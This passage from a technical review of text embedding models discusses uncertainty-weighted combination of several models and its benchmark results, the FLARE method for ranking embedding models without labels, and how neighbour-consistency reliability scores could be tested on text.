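$$(q_1+q_2)\cdot(c_1+c_2)=q_1\cdot c_1+q_2\cdot c_2+q_1\cdot c_2+q_2\cdot c_1$$

The first two terms are the similarities within each model. The last two compare vectors from different models, which is meaningless if the models' axes are unrelated. But two random directions in a space of 768 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, so these terms may barely affect the ranking. The sum would then behave much like an average of the two models' similarities, which doesn't require the models to share coordinates. The paper's retrieval comparison doesn't test this explanation, because it includes a method that combines the models' rankings but not one that averages their similarities.

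### What the weights achieve

The method had the highest average on all three main types of task. The table gives averages over the published results for each dataset, on scales where 100 is perfect.

| Task | Best single model | Equal weights | Fixed, tuned weights | Uncertainty weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search (5 datasets) | 77.3 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 79.6 |
| classification (5 datasets) | 67.0 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
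| sentence similarity (10 datasets) | 74.3 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 76.5 |

The paper also measured how much search results improve when the system declines to answer the queries it is least confident about. On a scale where 0 means no benefit and 100 means that the system always drops the worst queries first, the method scored 67.6. Equal weights scored 60.3, and the best of the other methods scored 65.2. The method's confidence therefore helps predict errors, although its lead over the best alternative was small.

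A smaller test with models for different languages had larger gains. The quality of the top ten results rose from 46.8 with equal weights to 59.7. Replacing the uncertainty weights with equal ones removed nearly all of this gain, while dropping the adjustment to the similarity lowered the score by only about one point. Using the best model for each language would have scored 66.5, so the weights picked the right model only part of the time. The choice of labelled examples may also have helped. The Laplace approximation used Arabic and English examples for the Arabic model, and Chinese and English examples for the Chinese model, so a low variance for Arabic text might partly reflect that choice.

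The covariance of the combined embedding is $\sum_k w_k^2\,\Sigma_k$. This formula includes each model's own uncertainty but not the distances between the models' means, so the combined variance doesn't measure disagreement between the models, although the paper describes it as capturing that. If every model has a small variance but each places a query among different passages, the combined variance is still small. NC would be low for that query because its neighbors differ from model to model.

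### Rating a whole embedding model without labels

Someone choosing an embedding model for legal contracts or medical records may have plenty of text but no labels. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, rank models for a given collection by how well each one's embeddings predict the embeddings of the others. For a model with embeddings $U$ and another with embeddings $V$, the score is

$$I(U\to V)=H(V)-H(V\mid U)$$

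The first term is the entropy of $V$, and the second is the entropy that remains once $U$ is known. A model's rating is the median of its scores against all the other models, with each score divided by the number of coordinates in $V$.

FLARE estimates both terms with normalising flows, which are neural networks that learn a probability density by transforming a simple distribution step by step. The flow learns to map one space to the other, so the models' embeddings can have different axes and different numbers of dimensions.

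Suppose one model's embeddings don't encode whether a contract is still in force, but the other models' embeddings do. The first model can't predict that part of the others' embeddings, so its rating falls. If only one model encodes this information, its rating doesn't rise, because the others' embeddings don't contain it. The rating therefore favors information that models share, which is a sensible guide to quality unless most of the candidates miss the same information.

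Jiang and colleagues tested eight models on 11 datasets that became available after the models' training data ended. They compared FLARE's ranking of the models with a ranking based on labelled tasks. The published abstract highlights the Spearman correlation of 0.90 on the best dataset, but the average was 0.70, and the correlation was 0.43 on three datasets. With only eight models, each of these correlations is imprecise. An earlier method that used the same idea but estimated density differently had an average correlation of −0.12.

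For someone choosing a model, the top of the ranking matters most. FLARE found at least two of the three best models on 10 of the 11 datasets, including all three on four datasets. Random guessing would find at least two on about three datasets. FLARE's rankings were least accurate for classification. The full comparison of eight models took about 75 hours on a graphics processor.

FLARE rates a model over a whole collection, so its ranking can't identify which contract has an unreliable embedding. The score is an average over texts, however, and each text contributes

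$$\log p(v\mid u)-\log p(v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are its embeddings in the two models. A low first term means that the second model places the text somewhere unexpected, given where the first model places it. This is a more flexible version of the residual left after a linear alignment, and it could serve as an uncertainty score for single texts. Jiang and colleagues don't test it for that purpose.

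### NC and PNC on text

None of these studies of language models and text embeddings evaluates NC or PNC, and Park and colleagues tested the scores only on image models. Their theorems don't depend on the type of input, so the bounds also apply to text. Experiments would still be needed to show whether the scores rank texts by reliability as well as they rank photographs.

In earlier tests on text, neighbour overlap did well for retrained word embeddings but ranked below CKA for language networks in Klabunde and colleagues' benchmark. Both results are for whole vocabularies or datasets, not single texts.

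The existing text benchmarks would make a direct test fairly simple. Researchers could embed the same passages with several text embedding models, compute NC for each query, and measure how much the search results improve as they remove the queries with the lowest scores. For PNC, they could add noise to the weights of one of these models and repeat the test. The reference set should come from the training data, but many developers don't publish theirs. Users would then have to substitute a public collection, and if it differed too much from the training data, specialised texts might have no close neighbours in it.
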